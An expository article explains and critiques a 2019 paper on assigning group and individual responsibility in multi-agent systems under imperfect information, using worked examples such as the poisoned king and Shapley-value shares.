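# "Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information" (2019): How Yazdanpanah and Coauthors Assign Responsibility in Multi-Agent Systems

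## The question the paper asks and the model it uses

A multi-agent system is a set of agents, such as computer programs, robots or people, that act in a shared environment, each with its own abilities and partial view of events. When such a system produces a bad outcome, it can be hard to say who is responsible, because often no single agent could have prevented it. In *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (2019), Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues give a formal test for such cases. Roughly, a group of one or more agents is responsible for a bad outcome if the outcome occurred and the group earlier had a strategy to prevent it, given what its members knew.

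### The poisoned king

A king receives the leaders of four communities, North, East, West and South. North has a pill containing 1 gram of poison, and East has one containing 3 grams. West has a pill containing 3 grams of an antidote, and South has one containing 5 grams. Four grams of either substance are enough to kill, but one gram of either cancels one gram of the other, so the effect depends on the amount left over in the wine. What the pills do and who has which is common knowledge among the leaders, meaning that they all know it, know that the others know it, and so on.

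During the meeting, North and East reach the king's cup first, and neither sees what the other does. West and South go next, also without seeing each other's actions or knowing what is already in the wine. The king dies, and his chamberlain investigates and finds that all four dropped their pills into the wine.

North and East had put in 4 grams of poison, enough to kill the king. West and South then put in 8 grams of antidote, which cancelled the poison. The 4 grams of antidote left over killed him. If just one of West and South had dropped a pill, he would have lived.

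No leader alone could have ensured the king's death or his survival. Yazdanpanah and colleagues ask who is responsible and to what extent, and they identify several overlapping groups. They start from what the leaders could have done, whereas a causal account would start from which pill caused the death.

### Aims and precursors

The nine-page paper appeared in the proceedings of AAMAS 2019, the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems, held in Montreal that May. Its five authors, Vahid Yazdanpanah, Mehdi Dastani, Wojciech Jamroga, Natasha Alechina and Brian Logan, worked in the Netherlands, Poland and England at the time. The paper is purely theoretical, with definitions, a few theorems and worked examples but no experiments. Dastani (2025) still teaches the definition with the four pills in the Utrecht University lecture slides *Causality and Responsibility in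 Multi-agent Systems*.

"Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information" describes two uses for its notion of responsibility. Before a failure, a designer can use it to check whether the agents assigned to a task have the abilities and resources for it, and whether the system can tolerate faults. After a failure, an investigator can use it to determine which agents are responsible, and a court or an organisation can base liability or sanctions on the result. The paper leaves the related idea of accountability to later work.

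The core of the test comes from Bulling and Dastani's 2013 paper, *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings*, which tied responsibility to the power to prevent. A group is responsible for a state of affairs if it can rule that state out whatever everyone else does, and no smaller group inside it can do the same. In one of their examples, two drivers will crash if both drive on, and a relative of one driver could avert the crash by poisoning that driver beforehand. Each of the three people can prevent the crash alone, so each counts as responsible, including the relative, who poisoned nobody. Bulling and Dastani accept this result and say that their notion carries no moral connotation. The 2019 paper also starts by treating responsibility as a measure of power.

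Two years later, Yazdanpanah and Dastani added degrees of responsibility in *Quantified Degrees of Group Responsibility*. They imagine a congress of five Democrats, three Republicans and two Greens who vote as blocs, with six votes needed to pass a bill. The Democrats can block the bill alone, while the Republicans and Greens can block it together but not separately. The Republicans supply three of the five members of their blocking group and the Greens two, so their degrees of responsibility are 3/5 and 2/5.

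In both papers a group has to prevent the outcome by a single joint action. Yazdanpanah and Dastani dropped that limit in 2016 and allowed strategies of several steps, but they still assumed perfect information, that is, that every agent always knows the current state of the system. Yazdanpanah and colleagues remove that assumption too. Bulling and Dastani had already remarked that it might be unfair to hold a group responsible if its members did not know that they could prevent the outcome. They sketched a version of their definition for agents with incomplete information, but their main definitions did not take it into account. For future work they proposed a closer study of knowledge, a way to say which agents were responsible at which states once an outcome has occurred, and a way to divide a group's responsibility among its members. The 2019 paper covers roughly these three topics. Yazdanpanah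 (2018) had also contributed a single page on the theme, *Group Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, to the report of a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany.

### The game structure

To say what a group could have done, one needs a model of the choices that were open to everyone and of what each agent could see. The authors use a concurrent epistemic game structure. "Concurrent" means that all agents act at the same time in each step, and "epistemic" that the model includes what they know. Jamroga had worked with such models before, for instance in 2007 with Thomas Ågotnes. Formally the structure is a tuple

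M = ⟨Σ, Q, Act, ∼₁, …, ∼ₙ, d, o⟩

and the king's case gives each symbol a plain meaning.

Σ is the finite set of agents: North, East, West and South. The model treats the king, who drinks whatever is in the cup, as part of the environment rather than as an agent.

Q is the finite set of states, the situations the system can be in. The king's case has seven states. In q0 nobody has acted yet. Four states describe the wine after North and East have had their turn: q1 (no pill in it), q2 (East's pill only), q3 (North's pill only) and q4 (both). In q5 the king has drunk and is alive, and in q6 he is dead. The set of bad states, B, contains only q6.

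Act is the set of actions, here 0, 1, 3 and 5. Each number is the weight of the pill that an agent drops, and 0 means dropping nothing. The function d lists the actions available to each agent in each state. In q0, North can choose between 0 and 1 and East between 0 and 3, while West and South have only 0. In q1 to q4, North and East have only 0, while West can choose between 0 and 3 and South between 0 and 5. Every agent takes an action in every step, but 0 is the only one available when it isn't that agent's turn. This lets a model with simultaneous moves also describe people who take turns.

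The transition function o gives the next state for each state and each combination of actions. If in q0 North drops 1 gram and East 3, written ⟨1, 3, 0, 0⟩, the next state is q4. There is no chance involved, since the same actions in the same state always lead to the same result. From the four wine states the system goes to q5 or q6, depending on what is left over in the cup:

| Wine before West and South act | Neither drops | Only West drops | Only South drops | Both drop |
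|---|---|---|---|---|
| q1: no poison | nothing | 3 g antidote | 5 g antidote, fatal | 8 g antidote, fatal |
| q2: 3 g poison | 3 g poison | nothing | 2 g antidote | 5 g antidote, fatal |
| q3: 1 g poison | 1 g poison | 2 g antidote | 4 g antidote, fatal | 7 g antidote, fatal |
| q4: 4 g poison | 4 g poison, fatal | 1 g poison | 1 g antidote | 4 g antidote, fatal |

Seven of the sixteen combinations kill the king. The example gives no actions for q5 and q6, but the formalism requires every run to go on forever, so we have to assume that the system stays in whichever of these states it reaches.

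The remaining part of the model is a relation ∼ for each agent, which records the pairs of states that the agent cannot tell apart. For example, North cannot tell q1 from q2, because they differ only in whether East dropped a pill, and North did not see that. East can tell them apart because East knows what East did. West and South saw nothing of the first round, so all four wine states look the same to them. Each ∼ is an equivalence relation, so it sorts the states into bundles whose states look alike to the agent. An agent must also have the same actions available in all states of a bundle, because otherwise it could tell some of those states apart by checking its own options.

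The model therefore represents ignorance in two ways. West does not know what South is doing because they choose in the same step, and the concurrent moves represent this without ∼. The relation is needed to represent West's ignorance of what North and East did earlier.

### Histories, strategies and outcomes

A history is the finite sequence of states through which the system passed to reach the present one, where each state must be a possible successor of the one before. The king's history is q0, q4, q6. It records only states, so it doesn't fully show what the four agents did. The step from q0 to q4 shows that North and East both dropped their pills. The step from q4 to q6 is ambiguous, because the king dies if West and South both drop their pills and also if neither does. The chamberlain knows that all four pills went in, but the history on which Yazdanpanah and colleagues base their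 test would be the same if West and South had not dropped theirs.

A strategy is a plan that tells an agent what to do in every state, including states that never come up. A group's strategy is a collection of such plans, one per member. Yazdanpanah and coauthors use memoryless strategies, in which the action depends only on the current state. *Comparing Variants of Strategic Ability*, a 2014 article by Bulling and Jamroga that the 2019 paper cites on this point, contrasts these with perfect-recall strategies, in which the action can depend on the whole sequence of states so far. An agent that sees little can sometimes make up for it by remembering what it saw earlier, so leaving out memory can make agents look weaker than they are. This doesn't affect the king's case, because North and East choose only once, at the very start, and West and South have seen nothing useful to remember.

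When a group follows a strategy, the other agents can still act as they like, so a strategy usually allows several courses of events. The paper writes out(q, Z) for the set of all infinite sequences of states that can follow from state q if the group sticks to strategy Z. For example, South alone might plan to drop nothing in q4. If West drops the 3 grams, 1 gram of poison is left and the king lives. If West does not, the king dies. The set includes one course of events that leads to q5 and one that leads to q6, so South's plan guarantees neither his survival nor his death. A strategy guarantees the king's survival only if no sequence in its outcome set enters B.

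So far, a strategy can use information that the agent does not have. Suppose that West keeps the antidote back. In q1 there is no poison in the wine, so South must hold the pill, because 5 grams of antidote would kill the king. In q4 there are 4 grams of poison, so South must drop the pill. The strategy "hold in q1, drop in q4" saves the king in both states and is a well-defined function from states to actions. But South cannot follow it, because South does not know whether North and East dropped their pills and so cannot tell q1 from q4.

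Yazdanpanah and coauthors therefore allow only uniform strategies, which prescribe the same action for agent a in any two states q and q′ that a cannot tell apart (written q ∼ₐ q′). This condition reduces South's plans for the four wine states from sixteen, one for each way of choosing between two actions in four states, to two, always hold and always drop. If West withholds the antidote, always holding kills the king in q4 and always dropping kills him in q1.

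Agents can carry out a uniform strategy, but they may not know that it will work. Jamroga and Ågotnes illustrate this in *Constructive Knowledge* (2007) with a robber in front of a safe, where a wrong code locks the robber in the vault. The plan "type whatever the code is" is not uniform, so a robber who has not seen the code cannot use it. If the banker has set the code to 23087, the uniform strategy "type 23087" opens the safe. The robber knows that some such strategy exists but cannot tell which one it is. The robber therefore lacks a known strategy, which is a uniform strategy that works from every state the agent considers possible.

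The king's wine shows the same gap. If the wine is in q4, West and South can save the king with the uniform plan "West holds, South drops". But they have no reason to trust this plan, since for all they know the wine is in q1, where it would kill him. The table shows that "West drops, South holds" is safe in all four wine states, so they can know in advance that it works. Yazdanpanah and colleagues define the outcomes of a strategy for a whole set of starting states, which is what they would need to require that a group know its strategy will work. But their definitions of responsibility use only the state the system was actually in.

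## Which groups count as responsible

### Two definitions and a theorem

Yazdanpanah and colleagues define responsibility for groups in a forward and a backward form. The forward form concerns what a group can still prevent. Let q be any state and B the set of bad states. By Definition 3.1, a group G is forward responsible for B in q if

1. G has a uniform strategy Z such that no sequence of states in out(q, Z) contains a state from B, and
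2. no smaller group inside G has such a strategy.

A group is forward responsible if it can keep the system out of B from q onwards, whatever the other agents do, and needs all its members to do so. This doesn't require anyone to have a duty, whereas in everyday speech a person who is responsible for preventing fires has a duty to prevent them.

The backward form applies once the system has reached a bad state by way of a history h. By Definition 3.2, G is backward responsible for B based on h if

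1. at some state on h, G had a uniform strategy that would have kept the system out of B from there on, and
2. G is minimal, that is, no smaller group inside G has the property in clause 1.

As in Bulling and Dastani's definition, clause 1 depends on what a group can do, regardless of what it actually does. Clause 2 excludes groups with unnecessary members. Without it, any group containing West and South would be responsible for the king's death, because those two can save him whether or not North joins them.

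According to Theorem 3.3, a group is backward responsible based on h if and only if it is forward responsible in at least one of the states on h. If this holds, an investigator could find the backward responsible groups by running the forward test on each state of the history and collecting the results. The paper gives no proof, and whether the theorem is true depends on how one reads clause 2.

### The four groups in the king's case

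The king's history is q0, q4, q6. The last state is already a bad one, so only q0 and q4 need checking.

In q4 only West and South still have a choice, and the plan "West drops, South holds" saves the king. Neither can save him alone, because the other can make either choice fatal by matching it. So West-South is the only responsible group in q4.

In q0 all four leaders have yet to choose. North and South can save the king by both holding back, because only East's 3 grams of poison and West's 3 grams of antidote can then reach the cup. It ends up with 3 grams of poison, 3 grams of antidote or nothing. South holds back in all four wine states, so the strategy is uniform. East and South can also save the king by both holding back, since North and West can then leave at most 1 gram of poison or 3 grams of antidote.

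North, East and West have a stranger plan, in which East drops the poison and the other two hold back. This leaves 3 grams of poison in the cup when South chooses. The king survives whether South does nothing or drops the 5 grams of antidote, which would leave 2 grams of antidote. This is the only plan that works for these three, so the strategy that makes them responsible for not saving the king requires East to poison his wine.

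North and West cannot guarantee the king's survival as a pair. If East holds back and South drops the 5 grams of antidote, the king dies whatever they do. Holding back leaves 5 grams of excess antidote, which is fatal. If North adds the gram of poison, the remaining 4 grams are still fatal, and West's pill only adds more antidote. Yazdanpanah and colleagues attribute this failure to a lack of knowledge, because the pair could save the king if they knew that East had dropped the poison. But seeing into the cup would not help them when East has held back, so they lack power over East and South as well as information.

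The pairs North-East and East-West also fail, as does every leader alone. For example, if East drops the poison, North may add the fourth gram, and West cannot then save the king without South. That leaves four responsible groups: North-South, East-South, West-South and North-East-West. The paper lists West-South only under q4, although "West drops, South holds" already works from q0. This omission doesn't change which groups are responsible, because a group has to qualify at only one state.

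The same four groups count as responsible if every leader sees the contents of the cup before acting. We therefore have to change the paper's running example to see how ignorance affects responsibility under the definition.

### What South could not know

Suppose North and East hold back, so the wine contains no poison, and West holds back too. South, who cannot see any of this, drops the 5 grams of antidote, and the king dies. The history is now q0, q1, q6.

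In q1, South could have saved the king without help by holding back the pill, because the cup would then have contained either nothing or West's 3 grams of antidote. "Always hold" is a uniform strategy that works from q1, so South alone is backward responsible by Definition 3.2.

But South could not tell q1 from q4, where holding back kills the king unless West drops the antidote. South had a uniform strategy that worked from the actual state, but not a known strategy.

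This verdict is hard to reconcile with the paper's informal rule, which requires that the group was able to prevent the outcome "given their knowledge". Requiring uniform strategies doesn't guarantee this. When only one decision is left, the requirement excludes nothing, because an agent can form a uniform strategy by taking whichever action works in the actual state and planning the same action for every state that looks the same to them. For last-minute choices like South's, the definition therefore gives the same result as one for agents who see everything.

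*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) raises this objection to the definition, using an example from the 2019 paper. A traveller needs water to cross a desert. One enemy, E1, can poison the canteen the night before, and a second enemy, E2, can later empty it. In the original, both act and the traveller dies of thirst. Yazdanpanah and colleagues, who adapted the case from a 1925 law review article, find neither enemy responsible alone. E2 made no difference by emptying a canteen that was already poisoned, and E1 would not have guaranteed the traveller's survival by leaving the water clean, because E2 could still have poured it out. Only the two together could have ensured that the traveller lived.

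Baier and colleagues compare this with a history in which E1 does not poison the water and E2 empties the canteen. Here E2 alone is responsible, because leaving the canteen full would have saved the traveller. Yet E2 did the same thing in both histories and, they say, knew the same things.

The last point holds only if E2 cannot tell whether the water is poisoned. The prose of the 2019 paper leaves this open, but the figure of the game seems to show that E2 cannot. Besides the actions, the figure has one E2 label and three E1 labels. If the labels marked whose turn it is, there would be one E1 and two E2s. The actual count fits links between states that look alike to an agent, with one E2 link between the two states in which E2 acts. On that reading, the objection is sound and E2 is in the same position as South.

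Their other example is matching pennies. Two players independently choose heads or tails, and the bad outcome is that their choices differ. Baier and colleagues draw the game as a tree in which player 1 chooses first and player 2 chooses without seeing the result. Suppose player 1 picks heads and player 2 picks tails. From the state after player 1's choice, the strategy "always heads" would have guaranteed player 2 a match. Player 1 had no strategy that guaranteed a match from any state on the history. So player 2 is responsible and player 1 is not, although neither knew more than the other.

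This example is less damaging because a concurrent game structure can have both players choose in the same step, and then neither is responsible alone. Yazdanpanah and colleagues model two children throwing rocks at a bottle this way. But the verdict should not depend on how the modeller represents two choices that nobody can see.

The order of choices should sometimes affect who counts as responsible. Shi (2024), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, uses the example of a clemency procedure from Montana, in which a board must recommend clemency before the governor can grant it. If the board recommends it and the governor refuses, the governor could have freed the prisoner but the board could not. If the governor decided first, the roles would be reversed. In this example, the agent who moves second knows what the other has done, whereas player 2 in matching pennies does not.

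### Requiring a known strategy

Baier and colleagues repair the definition by requiring the strategy to work from every state in the information set, the states that the group cannot tell apart from the actual one. They let members pool what they know, so a group can distinguish two states if any member can. The strategy must also match what the group actually did up to that point. The 2019 paper already has notation for such sets of starting states, so the main change to its definition would be small.

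Under this condition, South is no longer responsible on its own in the variant. The responsible groups are again North-South, East-South, West-South and North-East-West, because each had a plan at q0 and could know it would work. In the traveller's case, the two enemies are responsible only as a pair, whether or not E1 poisoned the water.

A drawback of the repair is that, in the variant, one of the responsible groups consists of the three leaders who put nothing in the cup, although South's pill is the only thing in it. Baier and colleagues use a separate notion, causal backward responsibility, to identify whose choice made the difference. A group is causally responsible if, with the other agents' strategies held fixed, it could have avoided the outcome by acting otherwise, whatever it knew. South qualifies on its own, because holding back would have left the cup empty. But East would also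 be causally responsible for the king's death on its own, because adding East's 3 grams of poison would have reduced the antidote to a harmless 2 grams.

Requiring known strategies also allows Baier and colleagues to prove a different link between forward and backward responsibility. In games where nobody forgets what they have seen and done, a group is forward responsible for the game as a whole exactly when it contains a backward responsible group for every bad course of events and no smaller group within it meets this condition. The theorem would not hold under the test at a single state. In matching pennies, that test would make player 2 responsible every time the coins differ, since showing the other side would have produced a match, but player 2 has no strategy at the start that guarantees one.

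The informal rule takes into account South's ignorance when choosing. One could defend the 2019 definition by noting that Yazdanpanah and colleagues reason from the standpoint of an "omniscient" judge, who knows the states of the system and how it evolved, and can therefore see that holding back would have worked. But that concerns what the judge knows when assigning responsibility, not what South knew when choosing.

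Naumov and Tao nevertheless cite the paper, along with their own 2020 article, for the stronger requirement in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025). They say a responsible agent must also know what the preventing strategy is, and they illustrate this with drawing straws. Alice holds a long and a short straw, and Bob picks the left or the right one without knowing which is which. Whichever he draws, the other straw would have given the other result. Naumov and Tao find it unacceptable to blame him for the result. Under Definition 3.2, however, he is responsible every time, because "always left" and "always right" are both uniform strategies and the one he did not follow would have prevented the result.

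The definition Naumov and Tao then give does require knowledge. In the basic case, the agent must have an action that works from every position it cannot tell apart from the current one. They also allow for agents who forget and so may not know what to do at some later point, as long as every action available there leads to a position from which the agent again knows how to succeed.

They study the responsibility gap, meaning the outcomes for which no single agent is responsible. They prove that, under perfect information, a procedure with two possible outcomes has no gap exactly when every course of events includes a point at which one agent could have ensured either outcome. The king's actual history has no such point. In the variant, South would have been in that position at q1 if the cup had been visible. Because it was not, South had no known strategy, so the death falls into a gap by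 their definition. Under imperfect information, the class of procedures without gaps lies strictly between the classes defined by two versions of this condition.

Some of the confusion may come from the word "uniform", which is sometimes used to describe strategies that agents know will work. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*, though their definition states the knowledge requirement separately.

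### Two readings of minimality

The variant also shows that clause 2 of Definition 3.2 is ambiguous. The clause excludes a group if a smaller group inside it has "the property formulated in clause (1)", which is having been able to prevent the outcome at some state on the history. Read literally, the clause compares groups across the whole history, and the paper's informal version agrees, requiring that no subgroup was able to prevent the outcome "in any state on h". But when Yazdanpanah and colleagues later translate the definition into logic, they pick one state where the group was able to prevent the outcome and require only that no smaller group was able to do so at that same state.

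For the history q0, q1, q6, the able groups in q0 are North-South, East-South, West-South, North-East-West and every larger group that contains one of these. In q1, they are South alone and every larger group that contains South.

If we compare groups across the whole history, South's ability to save the king alone in q1 rules out all three pairs, because each contains South. North-East-West still counts because none of its smaller groups could have saved the king in either state. The responsible groups are therefore South and North-East-West.

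If we compare groups only within the same state, the pairs still count as responsible. Starting in q0, South alone could not have saved the king, so North-South, East-South and West-South are all minimal there, as is North-East-West. South alone is minimal in q1, which makes five responsible groups.

The same calculation for the other wine states gives the following results, where "the original four" are the groups from the chamberlain's case:

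| Wine before the fatal choice | Minimal across the whole history | Minimal at one state |
|---|---|---|
| q1: no poison | South; North-East-West | South; the original four |
| q2: 3 g poison | South; West | South; West; the original four |
| q3: 1 g poison | South; North-East-West | South; the original four |
| q4: 4 g poison | the original four | the original four |

In q2 the king dies only if West and South both drop their pills, so either could have saved him by not dropping theirs. The readings agree only in q4, the case the paper works through.

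Theorem 3.3 holds only if we compare a group with smaller groups at the same state. In the variant, North-South is forward responsible in q0, which lies on the history, so by the theorem the pair is also backward responsible. Under the literal reading of Definition 3.2 it is not, because South could have saved the king alone in q1. On that reading, every backward responsible group is still forward responsible somewhere on the history, because if no smaller group could prevent the outcome at any state there, none could at the state where the group itself could. The converse fails, since the pair is forward responsible in q0 but not backward responsible. The University of Nottingham's repository entry for the paper lists no correction or longer version that might settle which reading Yazdanpanah and colleagues intended.

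The choice of reading changes the list of responsible groups, but individual shares of responsibility stay the same because every extra group contains a smaller one that is responsible on both readings. The literal reading makes the problem with knowledge worse in the list. North-South, East-South and West-South each had a plan at q0 that they could know would save the king. The literal reading removes these pairs because of South, who could not have known what to do alone.

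## How responsibility is divided among individuals

### The responsibility value

To get from the list of responsible groups to each leader's share of responsibility for the king's death, Yazdanpanah and colleagues use the Shapley value. Lloyd Shapley introduced this rule from cooperative game theory in 1953 to divide what a group achieves among its members.

Definition 4.1 gives every group G a score v(G), which is 1 if G is a responsible group or contains one, and 0 otherwise. The responsibility value of agent a is then

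ρ(a) = Σ [ |G|! (n − |G| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(G ∪ {a}) − v(G) ]

where n is the number of agents and the sum runs over all groups G that do not include a. The second bracket is a's marginal contribution to G. It is 1 if adding a raises the group's score from 0 to 1, and 0 if the score stays the same. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of G come before a when all the agents line up in a random order. An agent's share is therefore the proportion of orders in which that agent's arrival completes a responsible group. The orders are only a way of counting and have nothing to do with who reached the cup first.

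Four leaders can arrive in 24 orders. South forms a responsible pair with any of the other three, so South completes a responsible group by arriving second or third. If South arrives first, it has nobody to pair with yet, and if South arrives last, North, East and West already form a responsible group. South is second or third in 12 of the 24 orders, so its share of the responsibility is 1/2.

North completes a group by joining South alone or by joining East and West. Each happens in two of the 24 orders, so North's share is 4/24, or 1/6. East and West each have a share of 1/6 by the same count.

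Yazdanpanah and colleagues comment that "with more power comes more responsibility", and explain that agents with more poison have larger shares. This holds only loosely, since South has the largest share but no poison, and North, with a 1-gram pill, has the same share as East and West, who each have a 3-gram pill. Shares proportional to pill weight would be 1/12 for North, 3/12 each for East and West, and 5/12 for South. The Shapley value depends only on which groups could have saved the king, and North can replace East or West in any of them.

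### Power and conduct

In the variant where North, East and West hold back and South's antidote kills the king, South could have saved him alone. South completes a responsible group by arriving first, second or third, which happens in 18 of the 24 orders. When South arrives last, whichever of the others arrives third completes the group. South's share is 3/4 and the others have 1/12 each, on either reading of minimality. If a group counts as responsible only when it has a strategy it knows will work, the shares return to 1/2 for South and 1/6 for each of the others, because South could not have known that acting alone would work.

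If West and South had kept their pills in the chamberlain's case, the king would have died of the poison with the same history of states, so the shares would also be the same. South would get 1/2 for doing nothing, and the two poisoners would get 1/6 each. The shares measure power to prevent the outcome, and the agents' actions affect them indirectly by determining which states the system passes through.

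They also leave out how hard it would have been to use that power. North, East and West could have saved the king only by agreeing in advance that East would poison the wine, whereas West and South could still have saved him at the last moment. Both groups count equally. Yazdanpanah and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and propose that future work consider how complex a strategy is and how many steps before the outcome the group could have used it.

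### Three propositions about shares

Proposition 4.3 lists three properties that follow from the Shapley value whenever at least one group is responsible. The agents' shares add up to 1, agents who contribute equally to every group have equal shares, and an agent who never changes a group's score has a share of 0. If no group is responsible, because even all the agents together had no strategy to prevent the outcome, every agent's share is 0.

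Proposition 4.4 concerns two outcomes that have both occurred but need not go together, such as a murder and a robbery. Under the proposition, an agent's share for "murder or robbery" is the sum of the agent's shares for each. This contradicts Proposition 4.3. All the agents' shares for the murder total 1, as do their shares for the robbery, so the sums total 2. But "murder or robbery" is a single outcome, for which the shares can total at most 1. Proposition 4.4 therefore fails for at least one agent in every case that meets its conditions.

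A case with a single agent is a counterexample to Proposition 4.4. Suppose a burglar can stay at home, commit a murder, commit a robbery or commit both crimes. The burglar commits both. Staying at home would have prevented both, so the burglar's share of responsibility is 1 for the murder, 1 for the robbery and 1 for "murder or robbery". Proposition 4.4 implies that the share for "murder or robbery" is 2.

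The proof sketch relies on the additivity of the Shapley value, but additivity applies to the sum of two games, which is not the same as the game for "murder or robbery". If we add up each group's scores in two games, each individual's share in the summed game is the sum of their shares in the original games. The burglar scores 2 in the summed game, one point for each crime the burglar could have prevented, but only 1 in the game for "murder or robbery", the highest score Definition 4.1 allows.

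For games with scores of 0 and 1, voting theorists use a law called transfer, which Abe (2026) discusses in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*. Under this law, an agent's shares in two games add up to the same total as its shares in two new games made from them. A group wins the first new game if it wins at least one of the original games, and the second if it wins both. But the proposition doesn't follow from transfer either, because a group that could have prevented each crime may have been unable to prevent both at once. A lone guard, for instance, may be able to protect the king or the treasury but not both.

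Proposition 4.5 states that a single agent is the only responsible group exactly when that agent's share is 1 and everyone else's is 0. Whether this is true depends on how one reads the minimality condition in Definition 3.2. In the traveller's case, suppose E1 leaves the water clean and E2 empties the canteen. E2's share is then 1 and E1's is 0. If a group must be minimal across the whole history, E2 is the only responsible group, as the proposition states. If it must be minimal only at one state, the two enemies also count as a responsible pair at the start, and the proposition fails. Theorem 3.3 holds only under this second reading, so no single reading of the definition makes both results true.

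### Suzy and Billy's bottle

Causal accounts start from what agents did. Yazdanpanah and colleagues compare their approach with that of Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, using a story by the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls this preemption, where one potential cause forestalls another. Suzy's throw seems to be the cause, although the bottle would have broken without it.

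Under the 2019 definition, neither child could have saved the bottle alone, since the other might throw. The pair is the only responsible group, and each child's share is 1/2.

Chockler and Halpern instead give each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other facts that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six voters who chose the winner has degree 1, and the other five have degree 0.

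These degrees do not add up to a fixed total, since six people can each have degree 1. By contrast, Baier and colleagues find that when shares are based on the power to prevent an outcome, every voter in a secret ballot has the same share, which is 1/11 in both of these elections. This includes the people who voted against the winner, because any six voters could have kept the winner out.

In the bottle example, the degrees of responsibility depend on the causal model. In a simple model that represents only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy each have degree 1/2, because each throw becomes decisive if the other child does not throw. A more detailed model also represents whether each rock hits. In that model, Billy's throw is not a cause, so his degree is 0. Suzy's degree is 1 if we may hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, because whether the bottle breaks then depends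 on her throw without any further change. But this requires imagining that Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses even when Suzy does not throw. If we rule that out as unreasonable, as Chockler and Halpern suggest we might, Suzy's degree is again 1/2.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues mention only the degree of 1. Two of them, Alechina and Logan, had previously used a revised definition with Halpern in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (2017), which examines who is responsible when a team's plan fails. That definition counts the facts held fixed as well as the facts changed. In the more detailed model of the bottle, it gives Suzy a degree of 1/2 and Billy 0.

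Baier and colleagues defend equal shares for the two children. They object that the causal verdict depends on Billy's rock missing, which no one chose. They also replace the children with two assassins who shoot at the same moment, neither knowing about the other. Even if one bullet happens to arrive first, they argue, we would hold both assassins responsible. One could reply that both acted equally badly but only one killed the victim, which is how the law distinguishes murder from attempted murder.

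The assassins example also supports the 2019 definition less than it seems to. Suppose Suzy throws and Billy does not. Suzy still could not have guaranteed the bottle's survival alone, because Billy was free to throw. The pair remains the only responsible group, and Billy gets 1/2 even though he did not throw. By contrast, Baier and colleagues hold both assassins responsible because both shot.

### Blame and the medicated shooter

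Chockler and Halpern account for an agent's knowledge separately, with a degree of blame. This is the average degree of responsibility across the situations that the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the agent thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and they know that only one rifle has a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. If a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing about a side effect that kills the patient, the doctor may have responsibility 1 and blame 0. A court can also calculate blame from what the doctor should have known, and that blame may be high.

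Yazdanpanah and colleagues' notion of responsibility is less close to blame than they suggest. They consider the two close because their notion applies to agents and takes their knowledge into account. But South's share of 3/4 in the variant reflects the actual contents of the cup, while South's blame would depend on what South thought might be in it and what South expected West to do.

They also discuss an agent, A, who shoots B under the influence of medication. By their definition, A is not responsible for B's death, because the medication left A with no strategy to avoid shooting. In Chockler and Halpern's terms, A is causally responsible but may not be to blame. Under the 2019 definition, however, A is backward responsible if the history starts early enough to include a state in which A could have ensured B's survival by refusing the medication.

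Yazdanpanah and colleagues trace this example to Harry Frankfurt's 1969 article on moral responsibility. Frankfurt's own argument challenges their approach more than the example does. He imagined someone who stands ready to force an agent to act but never has to, because the agent acts willingly. He concluded that the agent is responsible despite having had no alternative. Under Definition 3.2, however, an agent who could not have prevented the outcome, even with the help of others, has no responsibility for it.

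### Shares that depend on what agents did

It is possible to keep the Shapley value and apply it to conduct. Baier and colleagues do this with their notion of causal responsibility, which holds the other agents' strategies fixed. If only Suzy throws, she gets the whole share. Applied to the king, their method gives the shares in the last column:

| Pills in the wine | 2019 definition | Known strategy required | Causal responsibility |
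|---|---|---|---|
| All four | South 1/2, others 1/6 | South 1/2, others 1/6 | West 1/2, South 1/2 |
| Only the two poison pills | South 1/2, others 1/6 | South 1/2, others 1/6 | 1/4 each |
| Only South's antidote | South 3/4, others 1/12 | South 1/2, others 1/6 | East 1/2, South 1/2 |

The causal shares differ between the first two cases, which have the same history. But when all four pills go in, the poisoners' share is zero, because leaving out the poison would only have made the overdose of antidote worse.

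In *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (2026), Karimian, Khan and Lespérance require a group to pass two tests to be held responsible. For the causal test, they find the smallest sets of moves that were enough to bring about the outcome, and trace them back to the earlier moves that made them possible. Each member of the group must have made one of the moves in such a chain. For the strategic test, the group must have been able to avoid the outcome by following a different plan while the others kept to theirs. This is weaker than the 2019 requirement that the group's plan succeed whatever the others do.

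In their main example, two killers each put half a lethal dose into a drink, a waiter serves it, and a guard who could have stopped this does nothing. The killers pass both the strategic and the causal test. The guard passes only the strategic test because the guard contributed no move. The waiter passes only the causal test because one of the killers planned to serve the drink if the waiter did not. If each killer can poison the drink only once, the guard and the two killers each have a responsibility of 1/3 under the 2019 definition. The combined test therefore separates the killers from the guard, while the 2019 definition treats them alike.

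Karimian and colleagues describe the waiter as an innocent bystander, but in their model the waiter escapes responsibility only because the killer has a backup plan. Without that plan, the waiter would pass both tests too. The waiter's ignorance of the poison does not affect the result, since all agents in the model can see the state of the game and everyone's past moves. Karimian and colleagues name knowledge as a topic for future work and do not divide a group's responsibility among its members.

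In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) divide responsibility among individual agents in games that involve chance. They take the strategy each agent followed as given. A group's score is the probability of the bad outcome if its members keep to their strategies and everyone else does their best to prevent that outcome. They then use the Shapley value to turn these scores into each agent's share of responsibility.

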